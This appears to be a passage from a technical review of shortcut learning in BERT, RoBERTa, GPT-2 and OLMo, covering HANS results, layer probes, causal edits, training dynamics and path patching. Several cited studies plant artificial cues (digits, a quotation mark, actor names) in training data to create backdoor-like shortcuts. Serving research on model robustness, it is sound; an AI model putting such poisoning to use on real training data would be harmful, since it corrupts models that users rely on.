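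BERT's accuracy was also 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Pretrained BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning removed this ability. They think the model did not learn from MNLI how to apply it to inference.

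Experiments with added training data support this explanation. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, and BERT then did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. But the improvement did not always carry over to new types of sentence. When they left out pairs in which a passive sentence entails its active version, BERT got all of these wrong. The training data still contained passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, so the model had probably learned that a passive premise does not entail its hypothesis. This shortcut needs even less computation than the subsequence rule, since the form of the verb and a nearby "by" are enough to recognize most passives.

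### A classifier on every layer

Testing whether the lower layers supply these cues requires a fine-tuned model, because pretrained BERT can represent shared words but does not yet treat them as a sign of entailment. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) turned each inference example into a sentence with a missing word for pretrained BERT to fill in, and BERT performed about equally well on both halves of HANS. The preference for "entailment" appeared only with fine-tuning.

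Wang and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP with a separate classifier on each layer's [CLS] state. They compared the classifiers on pairs with word overlap above 70% or below 30%, divided into biased pairs, where the overlap suggests the right label, and anti-biased pairs, where it suggests the wrong one.

Random guessing would score about 50% on both groups, and a classifier that used the meaning of the questions would do well on both. High accuracy on the biased group and much lower accuracy on the anti-biased group would suggest that the classifier relies on the shortcut.

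All 12 classifiers showed this difference to some degree. Those on layers 1 to 5 were only slightly less accurate than those on higher layers on biased examples, but much less accurate on anti-biased examples. The classifiers on layers 4 and 12 fitted the biased training examples about equally well, but the one on layer 4 had a higher training loss on the anti-biased ones. Wang and colleagues found almost the same trends in RoBERTa-base.

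This is the most direct evidence so far bearing on the argument about layers. It supports using a low layer as a bias model, but not the claim that the shortcut is specific to the low layers. The cue is just as useful to a classifier on layer 12, which also loses accuracy when the cue points to the wrong label. The low layers differ mainly in lacking the information that would help a classifier get those cases right.

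Wang and colleagues built a debiasing method around layer 4 and tried giving some of that layer's output to the final classifier at test time. Accuracy rose slightly on the ordinary MNLI validation set but fell considerably on anti-biased examples. They conclude that the low layer also contains some useful features.

One reason for caution about the layer-by-layer result is that anti-biased pairs may be harder for any weak classifier, whether or not it uses overlap. For example, BERT wrongly labelled "Is there a tutorial on how to use Quora?" and "How do I start using Quora?" as different questions. These share only two words, so recognizing them as duplicates requires some understanding of their meaning. The high scores on biased examples show that the low-layer classifiers learned something, but overlap may not explain all their errors on anti-biased ones.

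The other reason is that Wang and colleagues do not specify whether training each classifier in this experiment also updated the BERT layers below it. If it did, layer 4 may have carried the overlap cue partly because training its classifier changed the layer to do so. The experiment would then show that a low layer can learn to encode the cue, which is enough for building a bias model but is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

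QQP also tests only overlap, so the result may not extend to rules about sentence structure. *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) found that probe accuracy on MNLI and HANS differed most in the last five of BERT-large's 24 layers, which is evidence against the idea that such rules can be read from the lower layers.

### Which cues change BERT's answers

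HANS shows that BERT behaves as if it followed certain rules, but not which features of a sentence pair affect its predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this by editing features out of the pairs. They gave GPT-4o unlabelled MNLI examples and asked it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for a sentence pair. From 625 proposals, they selected ten distinct patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of a 5,000-pair sample.

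GPT-4o then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how much the edit reduced the classifier's probability for the label the pattern suggests. They counted a pattern as causal if the average drop exceeded three percentage points and was statistically significant. The table describes the patterns as the programs define them. Coverage is the share of pairs with the suggested label that contain the pattern, and the drops are averages over three training runs of BERT-base.

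| Pattern | Suggested label | Coverage | Drop (points) | Causal in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 88.5% | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 38.7% | 13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words in the pair | Entailment | 26.2% | 11.4 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 31.6% | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
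| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 6.4% | 8.6 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 9.1% | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.0% | 6.7 | BERT |
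| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 1.0% | 7.4 | Neither |

All ten patterns depend only on which words occur, which sentence they are in and how many there are, not on word order. By the estimates above, two or three layers would be enough to bring any of them to [CLS], so a low layer could provide the cues with the best causal evidence. The experiment covers only the whole model's output, not individual layers.

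BERT may still use subsequences and constituents even though they are not on the list. McCoy and colleagues counted only 1,346 pairs that fit the subsequence rule among MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, so a sample of 5,000 would contain about 17. Testing for constituents would also require a parser. But because these pairs are rare, BERT has little opportunity to learn separate rules for them, which again makes general word overlap the likelier cause of its errors on HANS.

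The drops overstate what each pattern contributes, because when a pair contained several patterns, the edits usually removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the figures as upper bounds. The overstatement is probably greatest for the pattern with the largest drop, which is having more than two shared words. Only 39% of the pairs with this pattern are entailments, barely more than the one third expected by chance, so the pattern alone is a weak cue. Removing it can mean replacing almost every word the sentences share, including "the", which may make the inference harder in other ways.

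A human reviewer also found that only 45 of 50 edited inference pairs kept their original label. In the other five, the new wording was slightly weaker, such as "rarely" in place of "never", which can justify a lower probability of contradiction.

The result for the last pattern is also uncertain. Its average drop was similar to that of several confirmed patterns, but the test had only 27 edited pairs and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the pattern as one neither model uses, but a small effect fits the data about as well. The evidence that the models differ is stronger for the three patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa's drops stayed below three points in all three runs.

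As a check, the method was applied to BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with a label, but replacing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed the predictions. None of the 13 testable patterns passed as causal, so the method does not count every strong correlation as causal.

Training BERT to rely less on the nine confirmed patterns raised its HANS accuracy from about 52% to 65%, though the result varied by more than four points between runs. This suggests that cues that don't depend on word order account for part of BERT's failure on HANS. Most of the gap between BERT and the linguists, who scored 97%, remains unexplained.

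### Sentence patterns in larger models

Shortcuts based on word order also occur in models much larger than BERT. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate a subject area with a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In their main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

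A controlled test used OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on 21,606 factual prompts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always appeared with the same pattern. The models were then tested on prompts that changed the wording or combined the names from one subject area with the pattern from another. The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned 13-billion-weight model.

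| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same area | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model did equally well with synonyms and antonyms, so its answer hardly depended on whether the prompt described two things as related or unrelated. When the prompt used a pattern from another area, accuracy on the training wording fell by 54 points. The two smaller models lost 51 and 41 points, so larger size did not remove the effect. But accuracy was only 13% when random words filled the same sequence of parts of speech, which weakens the suggestion from the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example that the sequence alone is enough.

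The design also made the models more likely to use the pattern. Shaib and colleagues worded all prompts neutrally, for example by stating that a place has "a fundamental association with" something, without mentioning countries. Apart from the names, the pattern was almost the only clue to which fact was needed. The experiment shows that a large model can learn such a cue and apply it where it no longer helps, but not that it would follow the cue over wording that made the question clear.

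Shaib and colleagues also tested for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. On a sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy with synonyms was 85% for instructions from the matching area and 48% for others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question.

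Shaib and colleagues also did not know which instructions each of these models had seen with which examples, so they counted an instruction as matching if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. An instruction that a model gets wrong will often stay hard for it after a few words change, even if sentence patterns play no role. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem and is the better evidence.

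Neither experiment examined individual layers, and Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models. In BERT, a linear probe extracts parts of speech almost fully by layer 4, and combining the labels of a few neighbouring words would take little more computation. A low layer of BERT could therefore plausibly supply this kind of cue too, but it is an open question whether the lower layers of OLMo 2 do.

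## Early in training and early in the network

The third step of Ghaddar and colleagues' argument is that models like BERT "quickly" overfit to lexical and syntactic cues. This step is about training time, where a cue is early if the model starts to follow it in the first small part of training. The steps about BERT's bottom layers are about depth, where a cue is early if the first few layers compute it. The two senses are easy to conflate in the argument because a simple cue may well be early in both, but neither implies the other.

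### Why an easy cue can beat a reliable one

Even logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, can favour an unreliable feature over a reliable one. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value of feature A, x_A, is 3y in 90% of the examples and −3y in the rest. The value of feature B, x_B, is always y. The model computes a score s = w_A x_A + w_B x_B and gives the correct label a probability of σ(ys), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

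Training minimizes the average of −log σ(ys). Each step of gradient descent changes a feature's weight in proportion to the average of σ(−ys) · y · x, where x is the feature's value and σ(−ys) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. When all weights are zero, this probability is ½ for every example. The first step is therefore ½ × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2 for A and ½ × 1 = 0.5 for B, each multiplied by the learning rate.

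With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.12 and 0.05. On biased examples, where A has the right sign, ys is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41 and the model is right. On anti-biased examples, ys is −0.36 + 0.05 = −0.31 and the model is wrong, although B alone would classify every example correctly. If A also had size 1, the first steps would be in the ratio 4 to 5, and the model would be right on all examples from the start.

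Further training reverses the result. Once A has made the model confident on the biased examples, they contribute little to the gradient, and the anti-biased ones contribute more. The anti-biased examples push A's weight back down while B's keeps growing. At the same learning rate, B outweighs A after roughly 100 steps, and the model then classifies every example correctly. Without the anti-biased examples, nothing would reduce A's weight.

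The 90% in this example is realistic. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and 89% of them are entailments. The sizes 3 and 1 represent how strongly each feature shows up in the vectors a classifier receives, which depends on the model. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes a body of research on how much of shortcut learning comes from the statistics of the training data and how much from a model's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Both are needed to put A ahead in the example, but depth plays no part, since the model has no layers to choose from.

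### What BERT learns first

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added an artificial cue to MNLI and tracked how BERT-base learned it. They put a digit before the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these examples, depending on the version of the dataset. In the 90% version, the digit was right in about 106,000 training examples and wrong in about 12,000. They used two test sets in which every hypothesis had a digit, always right in one set and always wrong in the other.

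Within the first 10,000 training steps, accuracy reached 100% on the test set with the right digits and fell to almost 0% on the one with the wrong digits. BERT showed this pattern in all four versions, and more clearly when the digit matched the label more often. The curves resemble the first steps of the logistic model, in which the easy feature also determines every prediction.

However, a digit in a fixed place is an unusually easy cue. Utama and colleagues tested natural shortcuts by fine-tuning BERT for three passes over only 2,000 MNLI examples, and repeated this with ten random samples. They divided the MNLI development set into pairs that a simple word-overlap model gets right and pairs that it gets wrong. BERT's accuracy was 79–85% on the first group and 56–59% on the second. When they divided the pairs using a simple model given only the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy was 72–77% and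 48–50%.

These gaps of roughly 20 to 30 points suggest that BERT learns to use overlap and telltale words from very little data. But even on the harder pairs, BERT did better than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing, so it had learned something useful for those too. Unlike with the planted digit, BERT still learns other features when the cues are natural.

A model trained on little data also differs slightly from a model stopped early. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT typically gave its chosen label a probability of about 0.4, barely above one third. Repeated passes over a smaller sample made it much more confident, which is why Utama and colleagues preferred that version as a bias model.

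BERT can also learn a shortcut later in training. In another experiment, Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP while giving less weight to examples that a weak model had solved, and gradually restored those weights during training. The more they restored the weights, the lower BERT scored on PAWS, and with full restoration it did no better than ordinary BERT. They conclude that a model can still pick up a shortcut near the end of training. Because the weights rose throughout, the experiment does not show exactly when this happened, but it does show that keeping BERT away from a shortcut only at the start does not stop BERT from learning it later.

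Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for the same pattern in individual words. They scored how strongly each word w is associated with each label y by p(w, y) · log(p(y | w)/p(y)), which is high for words that are both common and predictive. The top 5% of words by this score include negations, numbers, punctuation and words such as "the". They then used integrated gradients, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the words of the input. In 25.3% of the MNLI training examples, the word with the most credit was in the top 5%, and in 66.0% at least one of the three words with the most credit was. These figures are hard to interpret because the top 5% are common enough that a randomly chosen word would often be one of them too.

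To study when a model learns shortcuts, Du and colleagues gave every MNLI training example a shortcut score and split the training set into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. They trained on one half and then the other, checking the model ten times during the first epoch (one pass over the training data). When the high-scoring half came first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell when training moved on to the low-scoring half. They infer that a model learns shortcuts first in ordinary training too.

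The inference is partly circular. An example scores higher if the model after one epoch and the final model predict the same label and give credit to the same words. High-scoring examples are therefore, partly by definition, ones the model learns in the first epoch.

The training set-up is more informative about depth. Du and colleagues added a small network on top of BERT as the classifier, and they describe keeping BERT's own weights fixed during the first epoch. If they also did so here, the quick early learning took place entirely above layer 12, and BERT's lower layers supplied information about the words without any change to their weights. A model can therefore learn a shortcut very early in training by changing only the layers closest to its output.

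### Whether ease predicts what a model uses

If a model prefers a cue because it is easy, the model should need more counterexamples to stop using an easy cue than a difficult one. Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), using 20 artificial datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each dataset has a target feature that always determines the label and a cue that usually accompanies it.

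In one dataset, the target feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features and is grammatical. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is an ungrammatical counterexample because it has only the cue. Training began with 2,000 examples that had either both features or neither, so the cue worked as well as the target. Lovering and colleagues then introduced counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which the model became almost perfect.

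A feature's description length, the number of bits that the online code of Voita and Titov needs to transmit the feature's labels, measures how extractable the feature is. The relative extractability of the target is the cue's description length divided by the target's, so a high ratio means that the target is easy to extract compared with the cue.

Across the 20 datasets, the rank correlation between this ratio and the required rate of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. When the target was easier than the cue, models relied on it even without counterexamples.

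The effect can be large, as in a small network trained on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always whether the sequence contained the number 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to transmit. When the target was whether the sequence contained the number 1 (0.3 kilobits), the network ignored the cue once counterexamples made up just 0.1% of the data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched (398 kilobits), the network kept following the cue even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

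This helps explain why BERT fails on HANS even though, as Lovering and colleagues point out, probes recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy. BERT may still rely on word overlap if that is much easier to extract. For the argument about layers, the result supports the idea that models learn a shortcut because the proper solution is comparatively hard to extract, and not simply because the cue is available.

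However, the result does not show which layers provide the advantage, because Lovering and colleagues calculated description length by training the whole model to detect each feature, which gave one value per feature rather than one per layer. They also note that the correlation does not establish causation. The 20 datasets cover only three grammatical phenomena, so they are not 20 independent tests. Natural language inference also has no single target feature that a model could learn in isolation.

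If two features predict the training labels equally well, the labels don't determine which one a model learns. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a language model fine-tuned to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. The model classified by language rather than by type of text when it was tested on English code and Spanish prose. Language was in some sense the stronger feature for that model, although a person might have expected code to stand out more.

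A rare cue can also dominate a model's predictions if it reliably indicates the label. Du and colleagues put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the modified data. When they added the mark to every test hypothesis, the model labelled all pairs as entailment.

### Joining time to depth in image classifiers

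Neither learning curves nor description lengths show at which layer a model settles on its answer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced a measure for this, called prediction depth. They calculate it for one example in a trained network as follows:

1. Record the vectors that the network produces for all training examples at the input, after each layer and at the final output.
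2. At each of these points, find the 30 training examples whose vectors are closest to that of the example in question, and take the most common label among them.
3. Compare these labels with the network's final prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the nearest neighbours agree with the final prediction at every later point.

Suppose a network with five layers classifies a picture as a cat. The label predicted from the picture's neighbours is "dog" at the input, then "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat" at layers 1 to 5. It matches the network's prediction from layer 3 onward, so the prediction depth is 3. The definition uses the network's own prediction, whether or not it is correct.

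Baldock and colleagues also recorded when the network learned each example, meaning the training step after which its prediction no longer changed. Examples with a low prediction depth were learned earlier on average, across four image datasets and three types of network. This is the most direct evidence that being learned early in training and being resolved early in the network can be correlated.

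Their experiment with wrong labels is the closest to shortcut learning. They replaced 40% of the training labels in an image dataset with random ones. Early in training, the network assigned the mislabelled pictures to their original classes, and only later learned the wrong labels. In the trained network, the nearest neighbours of a mislabelled picture indicated its original class in the lower layers and its wrong label in the higher layers. A mislabelled picture resembles an anti-biased example because its obvious features suggest a different label from the one in the training data.

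In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (2023), Murali, Yu and colleagues use prediction depth to look for shortcuts. Much as Ghaddar and colleagues do, they reason that shortcuts are easier to learn than the features a model should use, that initial layers tend to learn easy features, and that networks learn easy features first. They therefore conjecture that easy features which the initial layers learn early in training are potential shortcuts.

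They tested the first premise by stacking two pictures, one above the other. Both pictures predicted the label perfectly during training, and the upper one served as the cue. After training, they blacked out the cue and measured how accurately the network classified the lower picture alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the average prediction depth of each kind of picture in brackets.

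| Lower picture (average depth) | Cue (average depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicles (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Vehicles (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Vehicles (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

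The network ignored a cue that was harder than the lower picture and relied almost entirely on one that was much easier. The last row is less clear because its results varied by about 20 points between runs. Overall, the pattern agrees with what Lovering and colleagues found, although the networks, tasks and measures of ease differ.

Murali and colleagues then trained a network to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the picture predicts the diagnosis but is a consequence of treatment. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

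Many of these X-rays had a low prediction depth. After the first epoch, the depths clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two clusters stayed nearly constant, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned more difficult images. In the initial layers, a method that shows which parts of a picture are influential highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. On other datasets with known shortcuts, a suspicious cluster was visible in the initial layers by the second epoch.

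Interpreting this warning sign requires outside knowledge about the task. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with a low depth are more often correct, so an easy task with no shortcut would also produce a cluster in the initial layers. Murali and colleagues consider the cluster suspicious because even radiologists find a collapsed lung hard to detect. A low prediction depth, like a probe's accuracy, does not show that the network's output depends on the information at that layer.

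### What a test on BERT would need

All these results on prediction depth come from images. Baldock and colleagues expected them to extend to other tasks but left testing this to later work. Applying the method to BERT raises some difficulties that do not arise with image classifiers.

Nearest neighbours depend on which vector represents the input. At depth 0, [CLS] has the same embedding for every input, so its nearest neighbours are meaningless. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens avoids this, but may obscure information about how two sentences compare.

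Nearest neighbours also depend on every direction in the vector. A white patch can dominate the similarity between two simple pictures. In BERT's lower layers, two sentence pairs may be neighbours because they are about the same subject, even if a linear probe could find their word overlap along one direction. Prediction depth would then place the shortcut too high in the network. Researchers should repeat the measurement with trained classifiers, like those that Wang and colleagues put on each layer for QQP.

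Pretraining also complicates the comparison. BERT's lower layers provide word information before fine-tuning starts, so finding a cue there after one epoch does not show that fine-tuning put it there. A test would need to compare the pretrained model with several stages of fine-tuning, using biased and anti-biased examples that are otherwise alike. Utama and colleagues' planted digits would be suitable. If the examples BERT learns earlier are also the ones it resolves in lower layers, examples with the right digit should have both a lower prediction depth and an earlier learning step than examples with a wrong digit that the model eventually gets right. Showing that BERT relies on the low-layer information would still require changing that information and observing the output.

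### Longer training and larger models

A model's reliance on word overlap can fall sharply as training continues, so the first steps of training don't necessarily decide how BERT generalizes. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) found this in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They trained models on MNLI for one or six epochs and tested them on the part of HANS about the lexical overlap rule. They measured reliance as accuracy on pairs where the rule is right minus accuracy on pairs where it is wrong. The table gives the median of six training runs, with accuracies in percent.

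| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Rule right | Rule wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
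| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 |

The difference falls with longer training in all four models, and at each stage it is smaller in the large version than in the base version. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changes, so ordinary test data would not reveal the improvement.

BERT-base's average accuracy over the two halves rises only from 50.5% to 52.8%, because losses on one half mostly cancel gains on the other. After one epoch, it labels 97% of the entailed pairs and 96% of the non-entailed pairs as "entailment". After six epochs, the figures are 62% and 57%. It no longer treats overlap as proof of entailment, but it can still barely tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-base does learn the distinction, and its average rises from 54.6% to 87.4%.

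The logistic model suggests how this could happen without new data. MNLI contains only 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, and these have little effect while the model can still reduce its loss on the many pairs that fit. Once the loss on those pairs is low, the exceptions make up more of the remaining gradient. A model that can learn from a few exceptions will then stop relying on the rule.

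Bandel and colleagues suspect that large models get this ability from pretraining. They measured how well pretrained models predict the words of 3,000 new sentences, using perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. On sentences to which language models assign high probability, BERT-large's perplexity was 4% lower than BERT-base's, and RoBERTa-large's was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's. On low-probability sentences, the reductions were 15% and 33%. The larger models' advantage was therefore greater on unusual text, but this comparison does not show that the same skill makes them stop relying on overlap.

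These findings support "quickly" in the third step of the argument but not "overfit", because further training on the same data weakens the model's reliance on the overlap rule. The timing of a layer-by-layer study also matters, since BERT-base follows the rule almost without exception after one epoch but often departs from it after six.

Longer training does not remove the shortcut in every task. On the Quora part of PAWS, the difference for RoBERTa-large fell only from 76.0 after one epoch to 70.9 after six. ELECTRA-large, the best model in that comparison, still got only 42% right on the pairs where high word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

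## Where in the network a fine-tuned model comes to rely on a shortcut

How early in training a model learns a shortcut gives little indication of which layers are responsible. The claim that a shortcut "starts in the lower layers" is also ambiguous about depth itself, because it can refer to any of these places:

- the layer where information about the cue enters a token's hidden state
- the lowest layer from which a classifier could extract the cue
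- the layer where the cue changes the model's output

Even a cue as simple as the word "not" can become available to a classifier in one layer and affect the model's output only much later. A classifier that reads the token "not" could use the cue from the embedding layer onward, but one that reads [CLS] could use it only after an attention head has copied the information there, which might happen in layer 1 or in layer 10. The cue may not affect the model's output until the final classification layer.

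Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed, but not necessarily where the model comes to rely on a shortcut. Fine-tuning can also exploit a cue that pretraining already made available.

### Probing BERT-large as its shortcuts develop

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux fine-tuned BERT-large on 25 to 16,000 MNLI examples, all labelled as entailment or contradiction. After each round, they probed the [CLS] state for whether the premise entails the hypothesis. They also trained one version on a mixture of 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS examples.

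For the probes, each sentence pair was turned into a question ("Does it follow that ...") and combined once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", so that exactly one of the two resulting statements is true. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe, Contrast Consistent Search, is trained without labels to find a direction in the hidden states along which the two statements get opposite truth values.

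Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measure reliance on the HANS rules as the gap between a probe's accuracy on MNLI and on HANS. The table shows the supervised probe's accuracy at layer 23 of 24. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Fine-tuning examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
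| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 83% | 83% |

BERT shows no sign of the shortcut before fine-tuning, since it does slightly better on HANS than on MNLI. Because both scores are low, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux repeated the test on DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT. It scored 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS without fine-tuning.

The gap opens between 1,000 and 8,000 examples, partly because accuracy on HANS falls by 12 points. This fall is smaller at layer 24, and Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux cannot fully explain it. The gap disappears after training on the mixture.

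The unsupervised probe never exceeded 53% on HANS in the versions trained only on MNLI. It averaged 65% to 70% on MNLI after 1,000 or more examples, but its five runs on the 16,000-example version ranged from 52% to 88%. The supervised results are more stable, so they deserve more weight.

The next table shows the supervised probe's results at different depths for the version trained on 16,000 MNLI examples. The last column gives the gap for the version trained on 8,000.

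| Layer | MNLI | HANS | Gap (points) | Gap with 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54% | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 50% | 56% | −6 | −3 |
| 10 | 57% | 55% | 2 | −1 |
| 15 | 61% | 57% | 4 | 0 |
| 19 | 61% | 57% | 4 | 6 |
| 20 | 77% | 53% | 24 | 17 |
| 21 | 84% | 57% | 27 | 17 |
| 22 | 85% | 69% | 16 | 19 |
| 23 | 86% | 72% | 14 | 15 |
| 24 | 85% | 67% | 18 | 16 |

Accuracy on MNLI stays at or below 61% through layer 19 in both versions. It then rises 16 points in a single layer in the 16,000-example version, while accuracy on HANS barely changes until layer 22. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that layers near the output contribute most to the shortcuts.

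But the gap does not measure the shortcut directly. Each dataset appears to have had its own probe. Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a probe trained on HANS cannot use word overlap to tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Its accuracy reflects how easily it can extract some other solution. A probe trained on MNLI can use overlap, negation or a sound solution. The jump at layer 20 therefore shows where the MNLI label becomes easy to extract from [CLS] in a form that doesn't help much with HANS. Training a probe on MNLI and testing it on the two halves of HANS would test more directly whether the extracted information is the shortcut.

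The layers below layer 20 may also encode the cue despite their low scores. The probes received only [CLS], while each hypothesis token could already encode whether its word occurs in the premise. A preliminary test used the average of all tokens instead of [CLS] and gave the same supervised accuracy on MNLI, but Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux report no such comparison for the lower layers.

These results show fairly clearly when the label reaches BERT-large's [CLS] token, but they reveal almost nothing about where the model computes overlap. They also come from a small part of MNLI's training set, and they combine the three HANS rules, which may develop at different depths.

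### Following a planted name through GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used interventions to trace a cue through GPT-2 from the input token to the output. They fine-tuned the model to classify two-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They had planted the cue in the training data, where one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones.

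In the main experiments, the shortcut occurred in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3% (the paper once prints 0.03%). Even this small number had a large effect. Averaged over four models, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. When the shortcut occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the models misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

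GPT-2 predicts the label from the last token of the input, so information about a name has to travel there from an earlier position. Because of the residual connections, the final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward networks, apart from normalization. If a component adds the vector z, its direct contribution to the choice between labels A and B is z · (w_A − w_B), where w_A and w_B are the output weights for the two labels. The sum of these contributions is the logit difference.

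Path patching tests what happens to the logit difference when one contribution changes. It requires three runs of the model:

1. Run the review with the planted name and record the logit difference.
2. Run the same review with a random name of the same length in tokens, and store the output of every component.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's output with the stored one along a chosen route, such as the route that leads straight to the final hidden state.

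Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planted name gives a logit difference of 2.0 in favour of "negative". Replacing the output of a late attention head lowers the difference to 0.7, so the head accounts for 1.3. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward network only on its direct path to the final hidden state leaves the difference at 2.0, but replacing it only where it feeds into the late head lowers the difference to 0.9. The feed-forward network therefore has no direct effect on the label, but its input to the head accounts for 1.1 of the head's 1.3.

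Eshuijs and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-2, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11. Head 2 in layer 11 had the largest direct effect on the label, and heads 10 and 6 in layer 10 had smaller ones. None of the feed-forward networks had a significant direct effect, but they did affect the label through these heads. The one in the first layer mattered most, and many later ones also contributed.

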